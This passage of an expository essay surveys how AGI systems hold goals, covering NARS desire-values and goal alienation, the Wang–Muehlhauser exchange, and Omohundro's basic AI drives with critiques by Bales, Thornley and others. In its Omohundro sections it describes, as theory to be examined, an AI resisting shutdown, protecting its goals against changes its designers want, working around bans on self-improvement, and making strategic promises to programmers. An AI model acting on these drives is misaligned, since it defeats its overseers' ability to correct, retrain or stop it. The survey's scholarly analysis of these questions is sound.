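He believes that OmegaClaw agents can already possess goals, because the goal an agent is pursuing spreads through the long-term memory that guides its actions. So far this is a judgement about the architecture. To test it, he proposes to copy an agent into a sandbox, delete the statement of a goal and some of the memories that support it, and time how long the goal takes to recover. In the summer of 2026 he said that the mathematics was done and the experiments had yet to be run.

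## NARS: many changing goals and no fixed utility function

Goertzel treats drift in a machine's deepest goals as damage that the machine should repair. Pei Wang expects the goals of any intelligent machine to change, and thinks a machine whose goals could not change would not be intelligent. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) began as a doctoral thesis at Indiana University in 1995, and he has since developed it at Temple University. Working versions exist, but none approaches human-level intelligence.

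### Starting from scarcity

NARS is designed on the assumption that its knowledge and resources are always insufficient, which Wang also made part of his definition of intelligence. *Self in NARS, an AGI System* (Wang, Li and Hammer, 2018) divides this assumption into three parts. The system is finite, so its speed and storage don't grow with the problem. It works in real time, so problems may arrive at any moment and an answer may lose value while the system looks for it. It is also open, so it has to accept any fact, question or goal it can read, including ones its designers never foresaw.

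A reasoner in this position cannot have the fixed axioms about the world that the Gödel machine needs, because new evidence may overturn any belief. It also cannot consider everything it knows. NARS keeps its beliefs and tasks in stores of constant size and gives each item a priority. In each working cycle it randomly draws a concept, a task and a belief, favouring those with high priority, and applies an inference rule that fits them. When a store is full, NARS removes the item with the lowest priority. It may answer the same question differently the second time because it has drawn different beliefs.

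### Frequency, confidence and expectation

NARS measures how well its experience supports a statement. If w⁺ is the amount of positive evidence and w the total amount, then

frequency f = w⁺ / w, and confidence c = w / (w + k),

where k is a constant that Wang usually sets to 1. Take again the dog that got food 4 of the 5 times it begged. The statement "begging brings food" has a frequency of 0.8 and a confidence of 5/6, or 0.83. With 400 successes in 500 attempts the frequency is still 0.8, but the confidence is 0.998. One more failure would lower the frequency to 0.67 in the first case and barely move it in the second. Confidence expresses how hard it is for new evidence to change the frequency.

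To compare statements, NARS combines the two numbers into an expectation, a cautious forecast of how often the statement will hold in the near future:

e = c × (f − 1/2) + 1/2.

With no evidence, e is 1/2, and it moves towards f as evidence accumulates. The 5 attempts give 0.75 and the 500 give 0.80.

Wang (2012), in a draft of his book *Non-Axiomatic Logic*, insists that frequency is neither a probability nor an estimate of one. A probability is the limit that a frequency approaches in the long run, and the system cannot know whether such a limit exists. Still, when k is 1, the expectation equals (w⁺ + 1/2) / (w + 1), which is what a Bayesian statistician would get from the same counts with one common weak prior. NARS differs from probability theory mainly in how its beliefs relate to one another. Probabilities have to be consistent across all statements, and Wang thinks a system short of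 time can't ensure this. In NARS, two beliefs may contradict each other until the system happens to consider both.

### Desire as a kind of belief

NARS stores a goal as a statement that it tries to make true. Each such statement S has a desire-value, which Wang defines in *The self-organization of goals*, a section of his online book, as the truth-value of "S is desired". This truth-value consists of a frequency and a confidence.

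*Assumptions of Decision-Making Models in AGI* (Wang and Hammer, 2015) makes the definition more exact by reading "S is desired" as S ⇒ D, "if S, then D", where D is a state in which all the system's goals are satisfied. A desire-value with a frequency of 0.8 means that, as far as the system knows, 80% of the consequences of S would be good for its goals. D is a theoretical device, and NARS contains no description of it. It lets NARS apply its rules for beliefs to desires as well, so the designers never have to specify the ideal state.

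The system derives new goals by reasoning backwards. If it has the goal Q and believes P ⇒ Q, it can derive the goal P. If the goal has the values f₁ and c₁ and the belief f₂ and c₂, the new goal gets

f = f₁ × f₂ and c = f₁ × c₁ × f₂ × c₂.

Wang and colleagues demonstrate this in OpenNARS, the open-source version. The program is given the statements that Michael sold a car and that Michael then became rich. From this one case it forms the belief that selling a car makes the seller rich, with a frequency of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.31. A user then enters the goal of being rich, with the default frequency of 1 and confidence of 0.9. The program derives the goal of selling a car, with a frequency of 1.00 and a confidence of 0.9 × 0.31, or 0.28. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a poor inference, but expect the system to correct it when it receives examples of people who sold their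 cars and stayed poor.

### Merging goals and choosing between them

A derived goal does not lead straight to action. Wang thought it would be terrible if a system began to act on one goal and then found that it had just destroyed a more important one. NARS therefore first merges the new desire-value with the evidence it already has about the same statement. The rule for this, called revision, appears in *NAL Specification*, a technical description of the logic. For two values from separate sources,

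f = [f₁c₁(1 − c₂) + f₂c₂(1 − c₁)] / [c₁(1 − c₂) + c₂(1 − c₁)].

The formula only adds up evidence. When k is 1, a confidence of c corresponds to an amount of evidence w = c / (1 − c), so a confidence of 0.5 corresponds to one unit of evidence.

Suppose NARS controls the heating in a shared house. One resident is cold and enters the goal "the boiler is on" with a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.5. Another, who pays the bills, enters the same goal with a frequency of 0.2 and the same confidence. Combined, the two entries contain 1.2 units of positive evidence out of 2, so the frequency is 0.6 and the confidence is 2/3. The expectation is 2/3 × 0.1 + 0.5, or about 0.57.

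NARS pursues a statement as a goal only if this expectation exceeds a decision threshold. A version of the program on the website of SWI-Prolog, a programming language, sets the threshold at 0.51, so it would turn the boiler on. A system with a threshold of 0.6 would leave it off. Now suppose a third resident, worried about a gas leak, enters the goal with a frequency of 0 and a confidence of 0.5.

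| Requests considered so far | Positive evidence | Total evidence | Frequency | Confidence | Expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cold resident | 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| And the one who pays the bills | 1.2 | 2 | 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| And the one worried about gas | 1.2 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.43 |

With a threshold of 0.51, the boiler stays off if the system has considered all three requests and comes on if it acts before reaching the last one. The residents' wishes are the same in both cases, so no fixed ranking of outcomes explains the difference. (The example also shows why a designer would want to give some requests far more confidence than others.)

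The threshold limits how far ahead the system plans. Suppose a goal has a frequency of 1.0 and a confidence of 0.9, and each belief linking a means to an end has a frequency and confidence of 0.9. The means one step away from the goal has an expectation of 0.79, and the means four steps away has 0.53. Five steps away, the expectation is just under 0.51, so the system ignores that means unless other evidence supports it.

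A goal that passes the threshold need not be the best option, because NARS compares pursuing a goal with not pursuing it, one goal at a time. It may pursue none of the available means or several of them. Like the heating controller that accepts the first good enough schedule, NARS has explicit goals but doesn't maximise.

### Why a derived goal can outlive its parent

Suppose the program trying to sell a car inherits a fortune, which satisfies its original goal. In the design in *Creating Friendly AI*, the goal of selling the car would immediately lose its value. An ordinary computer program is similar, since a subroutine never outlasts the routine that called it. In NARS, the goal of selling a car has its own desire-value and priority, so the system may go on trying to sell cars.

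Wang calls this goal alienation. It extends an idea of the psychologist Gordon Allport, who in 1937 described how human motives become independent of the needs that produced them. Wang gave two reasons for building it in. First, a system with limited resources can't keep and consult a full record of where every goal came from. Second, a goal may be worth keeping after its parent goal is gone, because it serves other goals or because the parent will return. For example, a system that has learned how to earn money may need money again next month.

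He also thought that much of what people admire in one another comes from this process. People play games and listen to music for fun, whatever purpose those activities once served. Many of the best scientists and athletes enjoy the work itself more than the money or fame it brings. He believed the motives that most distinguish humans from other animals are those that have moved furthest from their biological origins.

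But a derived goal can work against the goal it came from. A program that sells cars to make money will become poor if the market collapses and it keeps selling them at a loss. Wang accepted this risk. A system could avoid it by deriving only goals that it could prove consistent with its original ones, but he thought such a system would be as unintelligent as a conventional computer. The example of the Gödel machine gives his view some support, since a machine that waits for proofs may rarely get to act on one.

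Even so, his reasons don't fully support his conclusion that alienation is inevitable in any truly intelligent system. A system with scarce resources can't check every derived goal against its origins, but it could still reserve some of its time to check the few goals its designers care about most. Goertzel's guaranteed minimum for repair is a proposal of this kind.

### Many goals instead of one supergoal

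In *Motivation Management in AGI Systems* (2012), Wang concluded that an AGI should always have several goals that people specify separately. Some will be exact and fully achievable, while others will be vague and only partly achievable but will still influence decisions. The goals will often conflict, so the system will have to compromise. It will never consider all its goals in one decision, and it will not remember how it derived them all. Designers and users are responsible for the goals they enter, but the goals the system derives may not be consistent with them.

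He used this conclusion against two writers on AI risk. Yudkowsky had assumed that an AI might keep its goals stable through many self-modifications. Wang replied that only a system with axioms and unlimited resources could know the consequences of its changes accurately enough to do this. Omohundro had argued that almost any AI would come to want to protect itself and acquire resources. Wang agreed that an AGI was very likely to derive such goals, but denied that it would pursue them at all costs. Everyone has some goals that would be dangerous if pursued that way, and people mostly keep them in check with other goals. He thought ethics, for humans and machines alike, should aim to keep such goals from becoming dominant, not to prevent them from forming.

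In NARS, one goal can hold back another, as the worry about gas kept the boiler off. But revision can also make this harder. Acquiring resources serves many goals, and each goal from which the system derives it adds positive evidence. If ten goals each supply one unit in favour, the expectation is 0.95. Three objections as strong as the one about gas would lower it only to 0.75, still far above the threshold. Merging evidence therefore tends to make convergent subgoals strong, and somebody would have to make sure that the opposing goals were stronger.

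Readers on LessWrong, an online forum where many of Yudkowsky's followers wrote, were unconvinced. One, commenting on a post that quoted the paper, objected that the vagueness is in how people describe goals, and that an agent with formally definable goals has precise ones. This is true of NARS in the sense that every desire-value is an exact pair of numbers. But Wang's point still holds, because those numbers measure how much the system favours a statement and don't define what would count as fully achieving a goal like "serve people".

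### The case against decision theory

Wang and Hammer argued that decision theory and reinforcement learning make four assumptions that an AGI cannot satisfy. In decision theory, an agent should maximise expected utility, and reinforcement learning applies the same idea to rewards over a sequence of actions.

| | What the usual models assume | Why Wang and Hammer reject it for AGI | What NARS does |
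|---|---|---|---|
| Task | The agent selects from a list of all available actions | Finding or inventing the options is often harder than choosing | Derives possible means one by one and decides on each |
| Belief | Each action has a probability distribution over the states that may follow | Actions have unforeseen effects, and beliefs may be inconsistent | Stores separate statements, each with its own evidence |
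| Desire | One function gives every state a value | Goals conflict, change and lack a common measure | Builds desire-values from the goals it has considered |
| Budget | The agent can afford the calculation | Problems arrive at any time with different deadlines | Considers as much as time allows, then acts |

Wang made the objection about desire more briefly in his course notes, *Problem Solving and Decision Making*, where he wrote that AI researchers usually describe a goal as "certain, static, and complete". Wang and Hammer think the system should have to work out how desirable a situation is, whereas traditional models leave the practitioner to supply the answer.

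Wang and Hammer also rejected expected utility as an ideal for real machines to approximate, a view many researchers would keep even if they accepted all four objections as facts about those machines. They held that finding the best decision with enough resources and finding the best one without them are different problems with different solutions, so a designer who starts from AIXI and cuts it down is solving the wrong problem. For example, an agent with unlimited memory has no need to forget, but a finite system that never forgot would soon stop working.

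They showed that one can specify and run a detailed decision procedure without any of the four assumptions. They didn't report any test in which it chose better than a conventional planner, and they didn't reply to Omohundro's argument that others can exploit a system whose preferences are inconsistent. They also claimed, without proof, that NARS reproduces the traditional choice when all the options are known and mutually exclusive.

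More computing power would not obviously turn NARS into a maximiser. With more time, the system would consider more goals before acting, so its choices would depend less on which goals it happened to consider. In the shared house, it would always consider the request about gas. But its desire-values would still reflect its current goals, which would keep changing with experience.

### Wang's exchange with the Singularity Institute

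In April 2012 Wang debated these questions by letter with Luke Muehlhauser, the executive director of the Singularity Institute (Muehlhauser and Wang 2012, *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*). Wang had agreed that AGI was likely this century and might threaten human existence, depending on what one meant by AGI. Muehlhauser wanted researchers to speed up work on safety and slow down work on capabilities, which Wang thought was wrong.

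His main reason was that designers can't fix an adaptive system's goals in advance. Whatever goals they give it, it will derive others from its beliefs, which depend on its experience. A safe AI would therefore come mainly from "proper education, not proper design". He compared demanding a safe design to demanding that parents have only babies who will never become criminals. Since a theory of education for AGIs would require knowing how they work, he expected people to learn most of it by interacting with "baby AGIs". He thought controlling what a system experienced, especially early on, was the best available method, but conceded that it could not guarantee safety.

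Two of his other reasons apply however a machine handles its goals. People disagree about almost everything, so he wondered who would write the specification. A system with the right goals can still do harm out of ignorance in a new situation.

Muehlhauser replied that his conclusions covered adaptive systems too. He agreed that an AGI's instrumental goals, which it pursues as means, would change with experience. He expected its final goals to stay the same, and quoted the philosopher Nick Bostrom's version of the argument that an agent's present goals give it a reason to prevent changes to them. He argued that if a superintelligent machine's only final goal were to finish the video game *Super Mario Bros* within 30 minutes, people could be fairly confident that it would succeed, even if they couldn't predict each move. He thought the danger was that nobody knew how to give such a machine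 the goals that people actually want it to have.

Wang had not been able to get Bostrom's paper, but guessed that it made extra assumptions. The guess was right in the case of NARS, because Bostrom assumes an agent that considers a change to its final goals, predicts the result and decides against it. In NARS, an original goal can lose its influence without any such decision, when contrary evidence lowers its desire-value or its priority falls until it drops out of memory. Wang's distinction between original and derived goals also differs from Muehlhauser's between final and instrumental ones, because an original goal is one that somebody entered and has no lasting authority.

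Something like Bostrom's reasoning could still arise inside NARS. Wang and colleagues describe a "mental operation" that lets the system deliberately turn its attention to a concept. A sufficiently capable NARS might infer that it achieves a goal more often when it keeps the goal in mind, and derive a new goal of keeping it in mind. This new goal would compete with all the others and could lose.

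Neither Muehlhauser nor Wang proved his general claim. Muehlhauser's argument applies to agents that have final goals and use foresight to protect them, but he did not show that nearly all AGIs would be like that. Wang said that an AGI would necessarily be adaptive in his sense, but this follows from his definition of intelligence, which does not constrain what other engineers build. A machine that Wang would not call intelligent could still be powerful, which is why Muehlhauser had defined intelligence as the efficient use of resources to achieve goals.

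The more damaging reply to Wang came from a reader who accepted his comparison with raising a child and concluded that building an AGI sounded like a terrible idea. People are bad at educating children, the reader argued, and this child would lack the drives and physical limits that make most humans predictable. The reader added that Wang had given a reason not to fund safety research but none for continuing with capabilities. Another reader answered that an AGI's teachers, unlike parents, could monitor its thoughts, copy the versions that turned out well and raise it in a simulated world.

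Those advantages are real, but they depend on people being able to predict a system's later behavior from its thoughts and its childhood, which goal alienation makes difficult. Wang had denied that alienation meant losing control. He argued that an alienated goal still comes from a parent goal and a belief, so whoever shapes the system's beliefs also shapes its goals. But he told Muehlhauser that fully controlling a system's experience was practically impossible. If he was right about how goals change, the case for caution is stronger than it would be for a machine whose goals stay as its designers set them.

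### Goals in NARS since 2021

*Goal Generation and Management in NARS* (Hahm, Xu and Wang, 2021) gives the fullest later account. A new copy of the program starts with no goals and gets its first ones from users while it runs. It can derive further goals from beliefs formed by analogy or from a few cases, so it may pursue the users' goals by rules that are only guesses. The threshold is now a "personality parameter" for how cautious the system is.

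The examples are small. In one, the program has the goal of touching a finish line and already knows that it can jump over things. When an obstacle blocks the way, it derives the goal of jumping and then carries on. In another, it drives a car with the goals of moving and not hitting pedestrians, which don't conflict until somebody steps into the road. The program then derives evidence for braking and against driving on, and it brakes. No programmer had ranked safety above progress. The outcome depended on the strength of the two goals and on the system processing the pedestrian goal in time, and that dependence on timing would be a concern in a real car.

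Hahm and colleagues accept that over a very long life the program may stop pursuing its original goals. As a remedy, they mention that users could enter those goals again from time to time. This is much easier than proving that a goal will survive, but it makes the stability of the goals depend on people outside the machine. It also works only while the machine accepts their input, and a system with its own goals might one day derive a reason to refuse it.

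Researchers have also compared NARS with Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a set of reinforcement-learning problems. Such tests can measure how well a system without a reward function performs on tasks designed around one, but not how its goals would develop over years of varied experience, which was the part of Wang's disagreement with Muehlhauser that mattered for safety.

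## Omohundro's argument (2007 to 2008) that any design would become a utility maximiser

Wang expected an AGI to have conflicting goals that change as it learns. Steve Omohundro argued that a sufficiently powerful system would recognise that such conflicts harm it, remove them, and become an expected-utility maximiser that protects its utility function. Yudkowsky had already listed subgoals that many goals share, but he was describing a maximiser that he meant to build, whereas Omohundro claimed that maximisers would emerge whatever design people started with.

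Omohundro ran Self-Aware Systems, a company working on software that could improve itself. He made his case at length in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) and more briefly in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008), his paper for AGI-08. He presented the paper in Memphis on 3 March 2008, in a ten-minute slot. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applies the argument to almost every sufficiently powerful AI, "including all the systems we have discussed at this conference", one of which was OpenCog.

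### The steps, and the chess robot

Put together, the papers and talks give an argument in six steps:

1. An intelligent system has some goal and takes the actions it expects to achieve it. The goal can be anything, and the system can consist of neural networks, theorem provers or genetic algorithms.
2. Improving its own software or hardware helps such a system for the rest of its existence, so it will want to improve itself.
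3. A rewrite that subtly changed its goals would do harm for just as long. The system will therefore want a detailed model of itself and a clear statement of its goals, including how to weigh them when they conflict.
4. Unless its choices fit some utility function and some set of probabilities, it can lose resources and get nothing in return. It will look for these weaknesses in itself and remove them.
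5. Once it has an explicit utility function, it will protect it, because a future self with other goals would work against the present ones.
6. It will also protect itself and acquire resources, because almost any utility function gives higher scores to futures in which the system survives and has more to work with.

Omohundro (2008) opened with a chess-playing robot whose utility is the number of games it will win in the future. The robot would resist being switched off, because it would then win no more games. It would also break into other machines, copy itself there and steal whatever helps, because more computers mean more games. In a talk at the Singularity Summit, Omohundro (2007) had said that it would want to build a spaceship, since most resources are in space. Nobody programmed the robot to do these things, and he called such tendencies "drives" because a system will have them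 unless its designers explicitly counteract them.

Omohundro expected designers to try forbidding self-improvement, but he thought a ban would fail. An intelligent machine would treat the ban as a problem to solve. It might build a separate program to do the forbidden computation, or add a new layer of software that it could rewrite freely while leaving its original code unchanged.

*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a blog post by Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, disputes the starting point of Omohundro's argument. It argues that a chess program's goal has meaning only among the positions it searches, so more computing power would never lead it to consider stealing hardware. This is right about Deep Blue and similar programs, and it shows that "any design" was too strong. But Omohundro's robot has to model the effects of its actions on the world, including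 on itself. The AGI designs of the 2000s were meant to do that too, and a goal such as pleasing the teacher is already about the world.

### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The claim that a system must fit a utility function or lose resources rests on a theorem of the 1940s by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. It concerns an agent choosing between lotteries, meaning sets of outcomes with known probabilities. The agent's choices look like expected-utility maximisation if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

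- **Completeness.** Given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is exactly indifferent.
- **Transitivity.** If it prefers Memphis to New York and New York to Chicago, it prefers Memphis to Chicago.
- **Continuity.** With those preferences, a gamble between Memphis and Chicago beats New York for certain if the chance of Memphis is high enough, and loses to it if the chance is low enough.
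- **Independence.** If it prefers Memphis to New York, it also prefers a 30% chance of Memphis to a 30% chance of New York when the other 70% is the same in both.

The utilities come from the agent's own choices. If Memphis has a utility of 1 and Chicago 0, New York's utility is the chance of Memphis at which the agent is indifferent between going to New York and taking a gamble between the other two cities. If that chance is 70%, New York has a utility of 0.7, so the agent will choose it over a coin toss between Memphis and Chicago, which is worth 0.5. The agent need not calculate anything to choose this way. Later work by Leonard Savage, Francis Anscombe and Robert Aumann extended the result from roulette wheels to horse races, where the agent has to supply the probabilities itself.

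Omohundro described the theorem as showing that an agent must behave in this way or be open to exploitation. That goes beyond what von Neumann and Morgenstern proved. Their theorem links the axioms to a utility function but does not cover losing resources. Omohundro's claim also requires showing, for each axiom, that an agent that breaks it loses something.

Omohundro said at the Summit that it is hard to argue that a system which evolved in some complicated way will obey a particular list of axioms. He therefore recast the axioms as "vulnerabilities", situations in which an agent uses up space, time, matter or free energy (energy that can do useful work) and gains nothing by its own standards.

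### Paying to go round in a circle

Omohundro's simplest example of a vulnerability was a circular preference, such as an agent preferring Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. No utility function can represent these preferences, because the number it gave Memphis would have to be higher than itself.

Suppose the agent starts in Memphis with $1,000, and a driver charges $10 for each trip. In each city, the agent is willing to pay more than $10 to be in the next one.

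| Trip | From | To | Money left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Memphis | Chicago | $990 |
| 2 | Chicago | New York | $980 |
| 3 | New York | Memphis | $970 |
| 99 | New York | Memphis | $10 |
| 100 | Memphis | Chicago | $0 |

After three trips the agent is back where it began and $30 poorer, though it agreed to every trip. Inconsistent beliefs can also lose an agent money. An agent that puts the chance of rain at 60% and the chance of no rain also at 60% will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. It spends $1.20 and collects $1 whether or not it rains.

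*Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales, 2023), the fullest published examination of the argument, considers how far this method reaches. The philosopher Adam Bales reports that such money-losing sequences exist for agents that violate completeness, transitivity or independence, but that nobody has constructed one for agents that violate continuity. The nearest thing is an agent so afraid of some outcome that it would pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of it, a 0.01% risk, or any smaller risk. This looks odd, but the agent does get a lower risk for its penny. Bales thinks a well-designed AI might even behave like this, for example if it gave infinite weight to preventing infinite suffering.

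### Avoiding exploitation without a complete ranking

Completeness is also disputed. In a November 2007 talk at the Foresight Vision Weekend, Omohundro (2007) defended it by arguing that a system may have to choose between any two outcomes, and "It has to make a choice!" But an agent can choose without having a preference, as people do when they toss a coin.

A robot that plays chess and checkers might prefer ten chess wins to nine but have no view on how chess wins compare with checkers wins. Having no objection to either trade, it exchanges ten chess wins for ten checkers wins, and then exchanges those for nine chess wins. It is now worse off by its own standards. If the robot instead remembers what it has given up and refuses anything it likes less than that, it will accept the first trade and turn down the second. It then avoids this loss, though it still has no complete ranking.

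In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems that writers on AI safety had often cited to show that any agent which doesn't look like an expected-utility maximiser will follow a strategy that is worse for it than another it could have followed. Thornley found that none of the theorems states this. The one by von Neumann and Morgenstern, for instance, is about which preferences a utility function can represent. Bales wants to predict what an AGI will do, and suspects that an exploitation argument for completeness does succeed for that purpose, while Thornley is concerned with how the AGI will actually decide. The difference matters for the robot with the memory, because anyone who watched it through the two offers could describe it as ranking checkers above nine games of chess, though it has no such ranking.

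The theorem also does not require the utility function to stay fixed, because it concerns an agent's preferences at one time. A robot that loves chess on Mondays and checkers on Tuesdays can satisfy all four axioms on both days. It might still lose money by changing back and forth, if it pays a dollar every Monday for a chessboard and a dollar every Tuesday to change it back. A goal that changes once, as goals in NARS may when new evidence arrives, exposes the system to only one such payment. Omohundro's case for a fixed function therefore rested on his separate argument that systems protect their goals.

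### When utility ranges over whole histories

Even a system that satisfies the axioms may be no easier to predict. The heating controller's choices fitted a single ranking once Monday's cold house and Tuesday's counted as different outcomes. Bales points out that any behaviour can be made to fit in the same way, by assigning a positive utility to whatever the agent did and zero to everything else. The theorem therefore excludes no behaviour if utility can be assigned to whole histories.

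Omohundro's definition allows for this, because he counted an agent as exploited only if it loses resources without benefit according to its own values. A traveller who enjoys driving in circles is therefore not exploited. Omohundro also described a bird that attacked its reflection in a car bumper for hours every day for a month. He took this as a vulnerability in the bird's preferences and pointed out that the bird wasn't producing more offspring. Evolution selects for offspring, but whether the bird was failing by its own standards depends on what it wanted, which its behaviour alone can't show.

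Defenders of the argument reply that this shows only that a careless choice of outcomes makes the theorem empty. If the outcomes are fixed in advance as something ordinary, such as money or fuel, the agent in the circle of cities is plainly wasting them. The reply works, but it assumes something about what the system cares about, which the argument was supposed to establish. Bales suggests that such an assumption could come from the AI techniques people use now, whose descendants may produce AGI, or from a general tendency of successful agents towards simple goals. Either would make the prediction informative again, but would take away much of its appeal, which was that it needed almost no assumptions.

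The chess robot example relies heavily on such an assumption. The robot's goal covers all chess games, anywhere and at any time, and no number of games is enough to satisfy it. A robot whose utility function covered only one game this afternoon would also satisfy the axioms, but it would have very little reason to build a spaceship.

Recent literature uses these theorems more modestly. *Revealed Rationality* (August 2026) notes that most work on rationality in AI models documents whether they have one property or another, and proposes representation theorems as a more systematic foundation. If a model's choices in a test satisfy the axioms, some well-defined objective accounts for them, and the tester can ask what it is. The theorem holds in this conditional form. The tester also avoids the problem of whole histories by deciding beforehand what counts as an outcome, so the model can fail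 the test. The question is now whether a particular model behaves as though it has a utility function. Thornley's and Bales's objections to the older claim, that any advanced AI must come to have one, still stand.

### Would a system remove its own conflicts?

Omohundro thought a system would remove any inconsistencies that wasted its resources, and he contrasted this with animals. Evolution corrects only the mistakes that competitors or circumstances are exploiting now, so people make sensible choices in situations their ancestors often met and poor ones elsewhere. A system that can read and change its own code would look ahead to every situation that might arise. At AGI-08 he added the condition that removing the fault must be "not too expensive in terms of resources".

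A good deal depends on that condition. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, in *AI prediction case study 5*, separate a weak claim, that an AI of generic design could develop the drives, from a strong one, that it very likely would. They find the weak claim nearly certain. For the strong one they list several reasons for doubt:

- Working out the expected utility of every action takes too much computation, so a system could get only part of the benefit.
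- A maximiser sacrifices anything its utility function leaves out. A system that doesn't fully understand its own values might think it too dangerous to write them down as one function and act on nothing else.
- Being exploitable in theory may cost little in practice. People fall for extended warranties, but they don't hand over all their money in endless circles.
- A group of agents might agree to give up some individual rationality for the sake of cohesion.

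They also offer people as a counterexample, since people could presumably improve their own rationality more than they do. A reader objected that rationality is a means, so someone who gives up a little of it for pleasure is still pursuing what they want. This answers the example about pleasure, but not the observation that hardly anyone tries to become an expected-utility maximiser. *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (Häggström, 2018) also examines human motivation, as one of four challenges to the theory as the philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it. The other three are contradictions that arise from self-reference, a puzzle from physics raised by Max Tegmark, and moral realism, the view that there are moral facts for a machine to discover.

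Bales adds the example of a company board on which Alice, Bob and Carol decide by majority vote. Alice and Bob prefer plan X to plan Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board's preferences are therefore circular, even if no member's are. Companies keep voting this way despite fierce competition, presumably because the risk of exploitation is small or the advantages of voting are larger. Real exploiters seldom need circular preferences. They use force, false information or better knowledge of the stock market, and satisfying the axioms doesn't protect against these. An AI with limited time might do better to study finance than to make its preferences satisfy the axioms.

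His most interesting objection is that an inconsistent system may not want a consistent successor. If the agent that goes round between three cities designs a consistent replacement, the replacement must lack at least one of the agent's preferences. If it lacks the preference for Chicago over Memphis, it will pay to get from Chicago to Memphis and stay there, though the present agent considers Memphis the worse of the two. But the present agent will lose all its money if it keeps meeting drivers, so it has reason to fix itself if it expects to meet many, and to leave itself alone if it expects none.

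The argument works better for systems whose goals alternate in strength. Suppose a robot that can rewrite itself has a goal of playing chess and a goal of playing checkers, and each is stronger at different times. While the chess goal is stronger, the robot predicts that it will spend tomorrow on checkers. Judged by the chess goal, this is a waste, and the robot could prevent it by making that goal permanently stronger. CogPrime might do something like this if one goal had most of the attention when the system was considering changes to itself. The conflict would disappear, as Omohundro predicted, but the surviving goal would be the one that was strongest at the time. Omohundro drew a practical lesson from this possibility in the Foresight talk. He said that many AI systems had no explicit utility function, and that if designers didn't choose one, the systems would choose for themselves.

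Most of the critics would accept a weaker version of his conclusion. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes a non-zero pressure towards consistency in systems that already have some goals. Bales expects the pressure to be strongest in the situations a system meets most often, and above all where somebody is likely to take advantage of it. Neither predicts that the pressure will give every system a single utility function. With experience, NARS and CogPrime could both become somewhat more consistent and still remain what their designers intended.

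### Protecting the utility function

Omohundro argued, as Yudkowsky and Schmidhuber had before him, that a system would protect its utility function because it judges every proposed change by its current goals. He compared such a system to a person who declines to try crack cocaine, however happy they might be as an addict.

The system would protect its goals even from changes that its designers want. At AGI-08, Omohundro mentioned that people might like a chess robot to play checkers as well. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), he wrote that the robot would resist this change because it would then play less chess.

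He allowed three exceptions, all of which arise because the utility function is physically stored somewhere in the world that it evaluates.

- The function may refer to itself. If a system's utility is the length of time for which its stored utility function has the value zero, the best thing it can do is overwrite the function. Omohundro thought nobody would want to build such a system.
- The function may take up a lot of storage. A system might then delete the parts that it never expects to use.
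- The system may want other agents to see that it has changed. Omohundro credited this case to Carl Shulman, a researcher whose comments had led to several additions to the paper.

An AI can sometimes gain by changing its utility function where others can see the change. Suppose a rival AI can steal resources worth 20 points to the chess robot. Retaliating would lose the robot another 5 points and recover nothing, so a robot that cares only about chess would not retaliate. The rival can work this out, so it steals. If the robot adds a desire for revenge to its utility function and lets the rival inspect the code, the threat becomes believable and the rival doesn't steal. Judged by its original utility function, the robot is 20 points better off for having made the change.

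Omohundro grouped this with the other "odd cases", but it may not be rare. The same reasoning applies to promises. An AI that wants only paperclips, and expects its programmers to switch it off, has a reason to promise to look after their welfare. They have no reason to believe it, since it would break the promise once they were no longer a threat. If it can add their welfare to its utility function and prove that it has done so, they may let it run. Any AI that bargains with others who can read its code has some reason to become the kind of agent they want to deal with. Its new goals still might not suit people, especially if the others are AIs.

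The claim about goal protection also depends on how the system scores a change. This dependence can be worked out exactly in general reinforcement learning, the mathematical setting of Hutter's AIXI. Suppose the chess robot expects to win 1,000 games. It considers a rewrite, like the one the Gödel machine turned down, that would award a point for each of the next million seconds and leave it no reason to play. The rewrite would also free some memory, enough for one extra win if the robot kept playing.

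| How the robot scores the rewrite | Keep the chess goal | Rewrite it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the function it will have afterwards | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | Rewrite |
| By its present function, assuming it will go on playing chess | 1,000 | 1,001 | Rewrite |
| By its present function, predicting how it will really behave | 1,000 | 0 | Keep |

The general result is that the ability to modify itself is harmless to an agent's goal if and only if the agent anticipates the effects of the modification and evaluates the future with its current utility function. Omohundro's drive to preserve goals therefore depends on evaluating the future in this way, which Schmidhuber built into the Gödel machine. A system that learned to act by some other route might lack this drive and could lose its goal by accident, even if the goal was well defined.

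A chess robot whose utility was the number in its own win counter could wirehead by increasing the number without ever playing. Omohundro proposed defining utility by what happens in the world instead. He didn't explain how a designer would do this for anything harder to define than chess.

### Taking resources from places the system doesn't care about

The last step, from a utility function to a drive for resources, has the best formal support. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model that divides the universe into regions. An agent starts with a stock of resources and assigns some to each region at every step, which determines what it can do there. Its actions may change a region's state, use up resources or produce new ones. The agent's utility is the sum of scores, one for each region's final state, and the agent always follows the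 best possible plan.

Some regions may not matter to the agent at all, so that it gives them the same score whatever state they are in. One might expect it to leave those alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares define a "cheap lunch" as a series of actions in a region that gives back everything it uses and yields something extra, as solar panels eventually repay the energy that went into making them. They prove three things:

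- If a region the agent is indifferent to offers a cheap lunch, and the agent can take it without disturbing its best plan elsewhere, then at least one of its best plans extracts resources there.
- If those resources would let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without any, then all of its best plans extract resources there.
- The same is true of a region the agent cares about a little, provided the gain elsewhere is larger than the most it could lose in that region.

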